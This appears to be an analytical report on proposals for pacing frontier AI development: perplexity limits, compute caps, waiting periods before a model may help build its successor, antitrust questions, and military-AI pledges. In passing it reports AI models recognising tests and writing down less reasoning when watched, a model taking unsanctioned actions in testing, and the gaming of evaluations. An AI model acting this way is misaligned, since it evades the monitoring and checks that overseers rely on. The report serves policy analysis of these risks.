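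The test text is code from OpenAI's internal codebase that the company kept out of training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). The log-perplexities in the table are Pachocki's, as reported in the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The next two columns are calculated from them, assuming natural logarithms, and the probability is a geometric mean.

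| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | Abilities OpenAI connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model given open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
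| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Because a lower loss means a better model, a limit on capability would be a minimum allowed loss. The improvements in loss look small for such large differences in ability because much of any program is easy to predict. A model that already gets the easy tokens right can improve only on the hard ones, such as a line that depends on what the program is for.

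Perplexity has one clear advantage over Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which is that nobody has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. A model's perplexity on a given text is measured the same way whether people or machines designed the model.

Pachocki thinks an agreement is urgent because AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that monitoring will improve as quickly. OpenAI's pretraining loss already fell much faster in 2026 than before, though the company attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation.

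He wants developers to agree not to pass a first limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other programs read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, describes problems with the present method. Outside testers found that Astra identified about half of their tests as tests, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. A successor would help only if it still worked when the model had detected it or been told about it, and an agreement would have to specify how well it must work.

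Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date, as PYMNTS points out in *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A limit just above 0.70 would stop developers before the range where he expects new abilities. There may be little time to choose a limit because, according to thezvi, OpenAI's next internal model already scores better than GPT-6.2.

### Why tokens make the comparison unfair

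The same day, the researcher David Manheim objected that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). This lowers their loss per token even if they predict the text no better. For example, one model might read "unhelpful" as a single token and another as "un", "help" and "ful". The second model has three tokens to predict, but once it has seen the first two, the last is easy to predict.

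Suppose Calder and Marlow test their models on the same 1,000-byte file. A byte is a unit of storage that usually holds one letter or symbol of code, so the number of bytes in the file is the same for every model. To convert loss per token into loss per byte, the companies multiply it by the number of tokens in the file and divide by the number of bytes. Dividing the result by ln 2, or about 0.693, gives bits per byte.

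| | Calder | Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the file | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Total loss on the file | 200 | 217.6 |
| Loss per byte | 0.200 | 0.218 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.314 |

Marlow's model has a lower loss per token than Calder's but is worse at predicting the file. A limit of 0.70 per token would therefore stop Marlow and let Calder continue. If the companies instead set the limit at 0.175 per byte, which equals 0.70 per token for Calder, Marlow would not reach it until its loss per token fell to about 0.55. Calder would then reach the limit by cutting its current loss by 12.5 per cent, and Marlow by cutting its loss by about 20 per cent, so the better model would be closer to the limit.

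The conversion also closes a loophole. Under a limit on loss per token, a company could move its model away from the limit by switching to longer tokens, which would raise the loss per token without making the model any less capable.

Three OpenAI employees quickly replied to the objection, saying that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They are right that the arithmetic is easy. Manheim still complained that a company wanting a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs changing to be fair. Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" without fixing a formula, so this is a small fault in a first proposal.

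OpenAI's own series may have the same problem. thezvi mentions a concern that the published chart doesn't correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how the models split text into tokens. The newer method has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens. If OpenAI made no correction, the chart probably understates its progress since GPT-4.

Converting to bytes doesn't settle which text to test models on. Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 base model scored 0.819, about level with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had OpenAI's permission to use the same test code, and its model splits text in the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called this access a special case and suggested using bits per byte and new test sets for wider comparisons. OpenAI's models may also predict OpenAI's code better than a rival's model would because they have trained on similar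 work. Under a shared limit, this would require OpenAI to stop sooner.

### What a perplexity limit would miss

Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki admitting several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Besides being hard to compare across companies, it doesn't correspond to any task that people care about, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. The most serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't capture advances made after pretraining. For example, chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

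thezvi observes from OpenAI's chart that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had hardly improved on it in pretraining. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later training and from reasoning models. A 2023 agreement not to go noticeably below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit would restrict developers more now, because pretraining has been improving again starting with GPT-5.3, but a company that reached the limit could put all its effort into later training.

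Because the minimum loss is unknown, it is hard to decide how far apart to set successive limits. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove more than a third of the avoidable loss. If the minimum were 0.30, the same improvement would remove only about an eighth. Pachocki expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum, so developers could not assume that equal reductions in loss were equally safe.

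It is also uncertain whether lower perplexity caused the breakthroughs in the table. thezvi points out that everything about the models was improving at once. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki agrees that this was not obvious in advance. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, though OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out data. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from a few models at one company.

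A company might also cheat by deliberately scoring badly on the test. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a developer could surely raise a model's perplexity easily while barely harming the abilities it wants. Calder could leave code like the test file out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. Manheim thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but granted that deliberate sabotage on a known test would be simple. Keeping the test text secret until after pretraining would make such sabotage harder.

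Despite these faults, publishing the figures was useful. It also gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's progress, a drawback Pachocki acknowledged. Suleyman supported sharing measurements, but by early December no other developer had publicly accepted a limit. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Altman connected the proposal to the White House Accord, under which the companies had agreed to establish standards and best practices. Anthropic had not published comparable scores. thezvi wants it to, but suggests that securities law may prevent this until the quiet period after its share sale ends on 14 December.

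### Capability checkpoints and compute caps

A capability checkpoint would tie the limit to something a model can do. In the example in Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a model that could exploit software vulnerabilities on its own at a certain success rate would need to pass specified alignment checks before its developer trained or deployed it further. This works like the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks, except that all the companies would use the same test and the same threshold.

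Checkpoints measure abilities regardless of their source, so they would have detected the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But developers have to know what to test for. Pachocki expects models to gain abilities that nobody tests for today, and a model that recognises a test may perform below its ability. Developers could keep the checkpoints as the limits and use perplexity to decide when to run new tests, since a rough indicator is enough for that decision.

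Stein-Perlman objects to any limit on the models themselves because developers waiting at the limit would keep finding better algorithms and could leap ahead as soon as it was lifted. If China stole the algorithms, the pacing would probably end suddenly. He also thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, requiring such evidence would turn the limit into an indefinite halt, and the companies would be under great pressure to accept weaker evidence.

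He prefers to limit the computing power that goes into research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose what they use their chips for, with an independent auditor checking the disclosures. Companies would then move most of the chips used for capabilities work to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. In their illustration, the share devoted to capabilities falls from about two-thirds to a fifth. They estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

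Growth in computing power suggests why the delay would not be longer. Cutting the share from 66 to 15 per cent leaves a developer with less than a quarter of the computing power it had for this research. If its total supply doubled every seven months, as the world's stock of AI chips has been doing, the developer would regain the original amount after about 15 months. A fixed percentage therefore sets research back once, and growth then resumes from a lower base. Larsen and Dean say the delay would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

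A cap also requires a line between capabilities research and other work, which can be hard to draw. Making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen propose rules for drawing the line but concede that determined companies could get around basic record-keeping.

Opinions differ on whether computing power is the right thing to limit. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using chips more efficiently. A cap on computing power would slow the experiments behind these gains, but researchers could still find them with fewer chips. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, would combine a cap with restrictions on which models may do AI research,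 because the cap slows progress immediately and the restrictions work better over the long term.

### Would an agreement be legal?

American competition law is an obstacle to any of these limits that companies agree on privately. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. As Holland & Knight explain, courts weigh the benefits and harms of some agreements under a test called the rule of reason. Others, such as price fixing and plain agreements to restrict output, are illegal in themselves, and a good motive is unlikely to make them legal.

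An agreement to hold back better AI models could look like a restriction on output, depending largely on its form. The firm contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but it contains no shared limit. An existing law that protects joint research offers only partial protection, and private parties could sue even if the government did not.

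In his essay, Amodei raised the possibility of antitrust waivers. Current and former officials were skeptical, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use them to keep out competitors. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

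It is reasonable to suspect that a capability limit would protect the leading companies, but it would not necessarily do so. The leaders would reach the limit first, and smaller companies could catch up while the leaders waited. The limit would protect the leaders from competition if they also wrote the condition for passing it and chose one that only a very rich company could meet, such as a monitoring system that needs enormous computing power.

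Kanter's assurance doesn't settle the question either, because it covers less than Amodei wants. The present head of the antitrust division has mentioned a 2014 government statement on sharing information about cyberattacks as a possible model. That statement covers technical details of threats and defences, but Mondaq notes that it does not necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. The companies could probably share methods for testing a model, but agreeing not to build one is legally much riskier. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed special protection.

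Companies can reduce the antitrust risk by describing a planned agreement to the Justice Department and asking whether it would object. Stanley Woodward, who runs the antitrust division, has said that any frontier laboratory with a concern would get a meeting. A developer can also act without an agreement, as OpenAI did when it published its perplexity scores, but a company that adopts a limit alone faces the same problem as one that pauses alone.

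Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by setting the limit itself, because each developer would then be obeying a law instead of making a deal with its competitors. Amodei proposed legislation in his second essay, including a rule that would restrict how soon a developer may use a new model to build the next one.

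## Waiting periods before a model may help build its successor

A waiting period delays only the use of a new model for research on its successor, whereas a capability limit stops a developer at some level of ability. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic adopted a short waiting period, and Amodei asked for a law that would impose a longer one on every frontier developer.

### Anthropic's 14 days

The rule covers each new model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Anthropic will not use such a model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" during the first 14 days after training, according to a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that this work can start as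 soon as Anthropic has approved the model for internal use. Anthropic can still use older models for any kind of research.

Amodei supports the wait because it gives human researchers time to study a new model's character (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)) and keeps the model from starting on its successor straight away. He compares a waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away.

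Amodei also concedes that 14 days is far less than he wants from the law, and says Anthropic may lengthen the waiting period. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that Amodei describes this and his company's other new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could therefore drop the rule next year without breaking its word, but could not ignore it while it was in force.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* had already proposed the general idea of "AI development speed limits" as part of companies' safety policies. But Parekh believes Amodei is the first head of a frontier company to ask a government for one.

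### Five principles for a law

The speed limit is the fourth of five principles that Amodei wants Congress to adopt. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What the law would require | What Anthropic says it does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | Assesses risks before more powerful training runs |
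| Testing and auditing | Tests by a government agency or a licensed third party, with power to block release, training or internal use | Works with METR and the British and American government testers |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outsiders, on the model of bank supervision | Has admitted evaluators from METR |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend | Waits 14 days |
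| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment past set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety | Has delayed pretraining of its next model |

Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers thresholds to a cap on computing power for the fifth principle. He would let a qualified agency such as CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, set them, and suggests no figures himself. He also wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws, and companies to be liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the rules.

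Amodei objects to full recursive self-improvement but not to routine uses of AI, such as writing code that filters data, so the fourth principle has to separate the two. It would do so with a waiting period during which a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" may not help improve future frontier models. Safety work would again be exempt, and the agency could lengthen the period "substantially".

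Like a perplexity limit, a waiting period does not require anyone to estimate how much AI has sped up progress, because the wait starts when a model is finished, however much of the work AI did.

### How much a wait slows the loop

If each model must wait W days before it may help build the next, the self-improvement loop can repeat at most 365/W times a year. That is about 26 times for a wait of 14 days, 6 for 60 days and 4 for 90 days. A developer would reach these limits only if building a model took no time. If a model's successor is finished B days after the model starts to help, the loop repeats 365/(B + W) times a year.

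| Time to build a successor | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 26.1 | 6.1 | 4.1 |
| 28 days | 13.0 | 8.7 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Anthropic's rule slows the loop by about 7 per cent if a successor takes six months to build, and by a third if it takes 28 days, which is roughly the pace in OpenAI's definition of its Critical level.

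Even these figures overstate the effect, because they treat the wait as lost time, although the previous model keeps working through it. Suppose research goes m times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In W days, the old model does the work the new one would do in W/m days, so the wait delays research by W − W/m days. If three successive models had contributed equally to the doubling of Anthropic's progress that METR estimated, m would be about 1.25 for each. A 14-day wait would then delay research by less than three days per generation, a 60-day wait by 12 days, and a 90-day wait by 18.

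The delay grows with m. If a new model made research five times as fast, the 14-day wait would set research back 11 days and the 90-day wait 72. A waiting period therefore slows progress only slightly while AI improves steadily, but much more in an intelligence explosion. It would also rule out Ord's most extreme case, in which growth approaches infinity at a fixed date, because each cycle of improvement would last at least as long as the wait.

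But that holds only for improvements that need a new model. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *takeoff speeds presentation at anthropic*, lists retraining from scratch as a possible bottleneck on the self-improvement loop. It also lists better prompting, tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through long tasks) as sources of progress, and a developer can add these to an existing model. An old model that improves its own scaffolding during the 14 days has completed a small round of self-improvement without triggering a wait.

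### What counts as trained, new and safe

The waiting period starts at the end of training, but training has several stages. If the clock started after pretraining, the 14 days could run out before the reinforcement learning that follows was finished. If it starts after the last stage, the wording leaves open whether staff may use a nearly finished copy for research in the meantime. A stricter rule would start the clock when the company settles on the final version and would also bar research with earlier copies.

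Anthropic's checks before internal use also run during the waiting period, so if they take ten days, the rule delays researchers' access to the model by only four more days.

It is also unclear whose frontier a model has to advance. If a rival has released a better model, Anthropic could argue that its new one only catches up. Under the legal version, a developer could stay below the "significantly greater" threshold by improving its models in small steps. If ten successive models each score 5 per cent higher than the last, the tenth scores 63 per cent higher than the model before the first, yet perhaps none of them would have to wait. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that has already completed its waiting period, on a common measure such as the perplexity scores OpenAI proposed.

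The meaning of "model" affects how much the longer wait would interfere with current practice. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each had counted as a significant advance, a 60-day wait would have kept the first from helping to build any of the other three. The wait would have mattered a great deal if each model had helped build the next, but little if Google had developed them in parallel.

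The exemption for safety is the hardest part to define. Finding security flaws is an easy case. Anthropic's models did much of the work of finding the 18,000 flaws the company has fixed, and few people would want to delay using a new model to find more. But Anthropic is also reviewing its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment. A new model could be used in that review from its first day of internal use, and cleaner data would probably make the next model more capable as well as better behaved.

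Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge where safety work ends. The blogger at Tech Trenches objects that Amodei doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or recording which jobs used the new model. The blogger trusts only restrictions built into the software, because he has seen a coding agent twice ignore an instruction he had written in capitals. Anthropic could build in the waiting period, since it already confines its most sensitive models to restricted computing clusters. It could shut capabilities researchers out of a new model for 14 days and keep the access log. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, six METR researchers have had employee-like access since mid-October. They could compare the log with the date training ended.

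In September Amodei proposed SALT, the arms-control talks between the United States and the Soviet Union, as a model for a speed limit on self-improvement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* replied that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training a model's successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. A waiting period is easier to check than a rate of improvement, because an inspector needs only a date and a log, but the developer still has to let the inspector in.

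### Is it long enough?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wrote that a 14-day wait was so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the catastrophe he expects by 84 days. He calls this optimistic, partly because it assumes no progress during the waits. If the previous model keeps working during each wait and each new model makes research 1.25 times as fast, the six waits would delay the catastrophe by about 17 days. With a legally required wait of 90 days, Häggström's own method gives a delay of 540 days.

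Amodei answers that 14 days is a small first step, and that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately working on the next generation. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors have to. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever others do. Amodei disagrees with the premise, since he believes AI can be built safely and fears that authoritarian states would build it first.

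The arithmetic supports Häggström's position. If a 60-day wait would set Anthropic back only about 12 days per generation at present, the company could adopt one without waiting for Congress. The setback would become large only once new models greatly sped up research, which is when Anthropic would have most reason to want the wait.

The wait is meant to allow time for study as well as to cause delay, and an older model's work elsewhere doesn't shorten the time for study. Whether 14 days is enough depends on how quickly testers find problems. Freedom Bunker reports that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 17 unsanctioned actions by Claude Mythos 5 in test runs in late July. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a model of the same class, about seven weeks earlier, on 9 June. The institute might have found the behaviour sooner with earlier tests, but the case suggests that two weeks is tight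 and that 60 to 90 days is more reasonable.

Other critics also think the longer wait is too short. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, called it "too fast" and said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026)). At today's speeds he is right about the wait alone, but less clearly right about the whole plan, because the fifth principle would let an agency block a model altogether. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that such an agency could judge well. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies might carry on as before "with a stamp of approval". This objection applies less to a fixed wait than to the other principles, because even a model that has passed every test would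 have to wait.

### Too little enforcement, or too much power

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports most of what Amodei wants from the law but doubts that it would constrain companies in practice. He can't see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta couldn't easily game if they chose to, and he thinks compulsory tests could be just as ineffective. He wants Anthropic to explain how to prevent this. Amodei's answer is to make compliance compulsory, as it is for aircraft and medicines, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. This doesn't address Mowshowitz's question of how anyone would recognise compliance. Compliance is easier to recognise for a waiting period than for a risk report, provided that the law tightly defines the end of training and the safety exemption.

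Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, has the opposite worry. He says Amodei writes pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects that rules only companies with large legal teams can follow will keep newcomers out of the market.

Amodei would require the authorities to follow clear procedures before they blocked a model, and would exempt smaller companies. A waiting period would also have little effect on newcomers, since it applies only to models that are well ahead. But an official who could extend the wait from 90 days to a year for one company's model could decide which company led the industry, so a law would need to state the grounds for an extension and allow an appeal.

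Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that studies AI law, liked the essay but didn't believe Anthropic would act on it. He noted that the company had so far backed only one federal bill, a draft of its own that became public in October. According to Tech Trenches, that draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state laws, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would change that part.

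Amodei has since promised to make the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock proposed an easy test, in which somebody writes the strong bill that the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it. The speed limit has no bill or sponsor yet. According to Punto Informatico, the new Democratic majority in Congress improves the chances of a law, but President Trump could veto it.

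### Rivals and China

No other company appears to have adopted a waiting period by early December. OpenAI's essay of the same day proposed shared limits on capability, but Altman and Brockman did not promise to keep new models away from research in the meantime. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in June that there was no chance of a slowdown, even leaving China aside, because "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk has since endorsed pacing, but xAI has not announced a waiting period.

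A law would remove this problem among American companies, but not between them and Chinese ones. Amodei writes that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A full 90-day delay would use up half of a six-month lead in a single generation, though at today's speeds the wait would use up about 18 days, or a tenth. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and he would protect it with stricter controls on chip exports and limits on China's remote use of foreign data centres.

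The New Indian Express cites a game-theoretic paper from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that casts doubt on the second part of that answer. In one case, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chip supply is cut. If that is right, export controls might preserve the American lead for a time but wouldn't persuade Chinese companies to wait too. Shared evidence about what new models do in their first weeks might do more to persuade them, and a waiting period would help to produce that evidence.

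Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, suggested in June that the company with the best model should give everyone else access to it but never use it for its own frontier research (Willison (2026)). He argued that this would by definition stop the frontier from advancing, but a rival could still advance it by using the model to build a better one. Howard does not want a slowdown himself. His point was that a company that does want one should start by restricting itself, and the 14-day rule is a small step towards that.

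### A wait without a date

The Future of Life Institute, which had published the Asilomar Principles, asked for something stricter two months before Anthropic's announcement. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, responded to a joint call by heads of state for control of frontier AI. He wrote that countries should press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, "until the research to make it safe has been done", as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had urged. Brakel also asked governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future US-China agreement, and not to shield AI companies from liability.

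Under Amodei's rule, a model may start work on its successor after a fixed number of days, even if the people studying it have understood nothing about it. Brakel's limit would last until they understood the model. This suits the danger better, but it leaves open who decides that the research is finished and what exactly is limited, so a company could comply by giving up very little. The two rules could be combined by making a model wait at least 60 days, and after that until an outside evaluator had confirmed that a stated list of tests was complete. Amodei's agency could do something close to this by using its power to extend the wait, if the law required it.

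## What governments have pledged about arms races and frontier AI

Brakel's proposal depends on governments being willing to press companies to hold back. Many of those governments also compete with one another in AI, and they began discussing its military uses long before they discussed frontier models. Principle 18 of the Asilomar list opposed an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons but did not specify who should prevent one. When the list was published, states had been discussing such weapons in Geneva for almost three years.

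### The talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon uses sensor data to choose and attack targets without a person selecting each one. The Geneva talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. The parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a director of the organisation blames years of stalemate largely on states that used the consensus rule to obstruct the talks.

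By autumn 2026, a group of government experts had drawn up "elements for an instrument", and campaigners wanted states to spend one year turning these into a binding protocol. In October, 163 states backed negotiations in a non-binding vote in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*.

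The treaty's parties met on 16 November for their five-yearly review conference. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it objected to letting observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, join the debate. By the end of the talks on 21 November, the parties had agreed that the experts would spend two years developing an instrument and would recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

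Some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to the conference president (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*), so the parties settled on a weaker verb. A mandate to negotiate a protocol would have settled that there should be new law, leaving only its content open. Under the mandate they adopted, two years of work could end in voluntary guidelines instead. The experts must also work by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block a binding text again in 2028.

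Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though the secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and it has the better case. The experts' previous 2023 mandate was to write elements of an instrument without prejudging its legal nature. They may now write the instrument itself, but its legal nature is still undecided.

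### Who resists a binding ban, and why

Russia argues that existing humanitarian law regulates autonomous weapons, according to The Insider, a Russian news site. That law forbids attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. More than 100 states reply that machines that choose targets raise new problems, such as who is responsible when a weapon that nobody aimed kills the wrong person.

The United States has proposed five years of work on non-binding guidelines. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, American officials argued that automation could make weapons more accurate and so spare civilians. Weld had predicted this argument when he discussed the Asilomar principles. The argument may be right about particular weapons, but it is no reason to reject a treaty that would ban only unpredictable weapons and those that target people. The Red Cross has proposed banning those two categories and placing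 looser restrictions on the rest.

News reports conflict on whether France and Germany wanted binding rules on killer robots. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, drawing on The Guardian, lists them with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, drawing on NPR, puts them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. Both reports could be partly right if a government voted for negotiations in New York but argued for a softer text in Geneva.

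China abstained in October but was open to a new protocol in November, according to Antena 3. Its position depends on a narrow definition. In a 2018 paper, China listed five features of the weapons that concerned it, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it starts and that it can learn and expand its own abilities beyond what people expect, which is a kind of self-improvement. If a weapon must have all five, one with an off switch falls outside the definition, and China could accept a ban without giving up anything it is likely to build.

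Whether a race is already under way also depends on definitions. IBTimes UK reports that experts see no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* cites activists who say drones able to strike by themselves have appeared in a few conflicts. Either way, armies are already using AI to find targets faster.

The 163 states could avoid Russia's veto by leaving the Geneva talks and writing a treaty among themselves, as a group of states did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States and Russia never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and a similar treaty on autonomous weapons might not include the countries most likely to enter an arms race. It could still make such weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use.

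At a conference in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of voluntary principles for the military use of AI. The United States and China did not sign. The Dutch defence minister told Reuters that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because none wanted to restrict itself more than its adversaries did.

### Google's promise not to build weapons

States need suppliers, so suppliers could slow an arms race without a treaty by refusing to take part. In June 2018 Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Thousands of its employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's technology to analyse drone footage. Google said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity,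 training, and search and rescue.

The promise clearly ruled out guidance software for a missile, but the phrase "principal purpose" made it a weaker limit on general tools, which are most of what Google sells. If an army ran its payroll and its target lists on the same cloud service, Google could argue that the service's principal purpose was not to injure anyone.

On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI principles that left out the promise. In a blog post, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". The principles call for human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but they don't exclude any type of product.

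Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, objected that the company had dropped the commitment without consulting its employees or the public. Margaret Mitchell, who used to help lead Google's ethical AI team, said the company would probably now work on technology that can kill people. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International also condemned the decision. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, welcomed the change, saying that American companies should support the people who defend their country.

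In their post, Hassabis and Manyika give a reason for helping democratic armies, but Google's old principles already allowed that. To justify dropping the promise, they needed to argue that democracies would fall behind without Google's help on weapons in particular. There is a case for this, since AI has become important to air defence and drone warfare, but they don't make it.

Google publicly withdrew its promise rather than breaking it, but its post didn't mention weapons, and readers learned of the removal from journalists who compared the two versions of the principles. A related promise may still apply. In July 2018 Google DeepMind and its founders, including Hassabis, signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. A change to Google's own principles doesn't cancel that pledge. But the pledge covers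 only autonomous weapons, so Google could keep it while helping to build weapons that people aim and fire.

### Four summits

Google gave rivalry between states as its reason, but this rivalry hardly appears in the declarations from the four global AI summits. The first summit was held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and the others followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

| Summit | Loss of control | Self-improvement | Competition | Who signed or declined |
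|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Names unintended problems of control as a source of serious risk | Not mentioned | Nothing on racing | 28 countries and the EU signed, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Names models that evade human oversight | Names self-copying and adaptation without human approval | Nothing on racing | 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement; China did not |
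| Paris, February 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Warns against concentrated markets | About 60 signatories, including China; the US and Britain declined |
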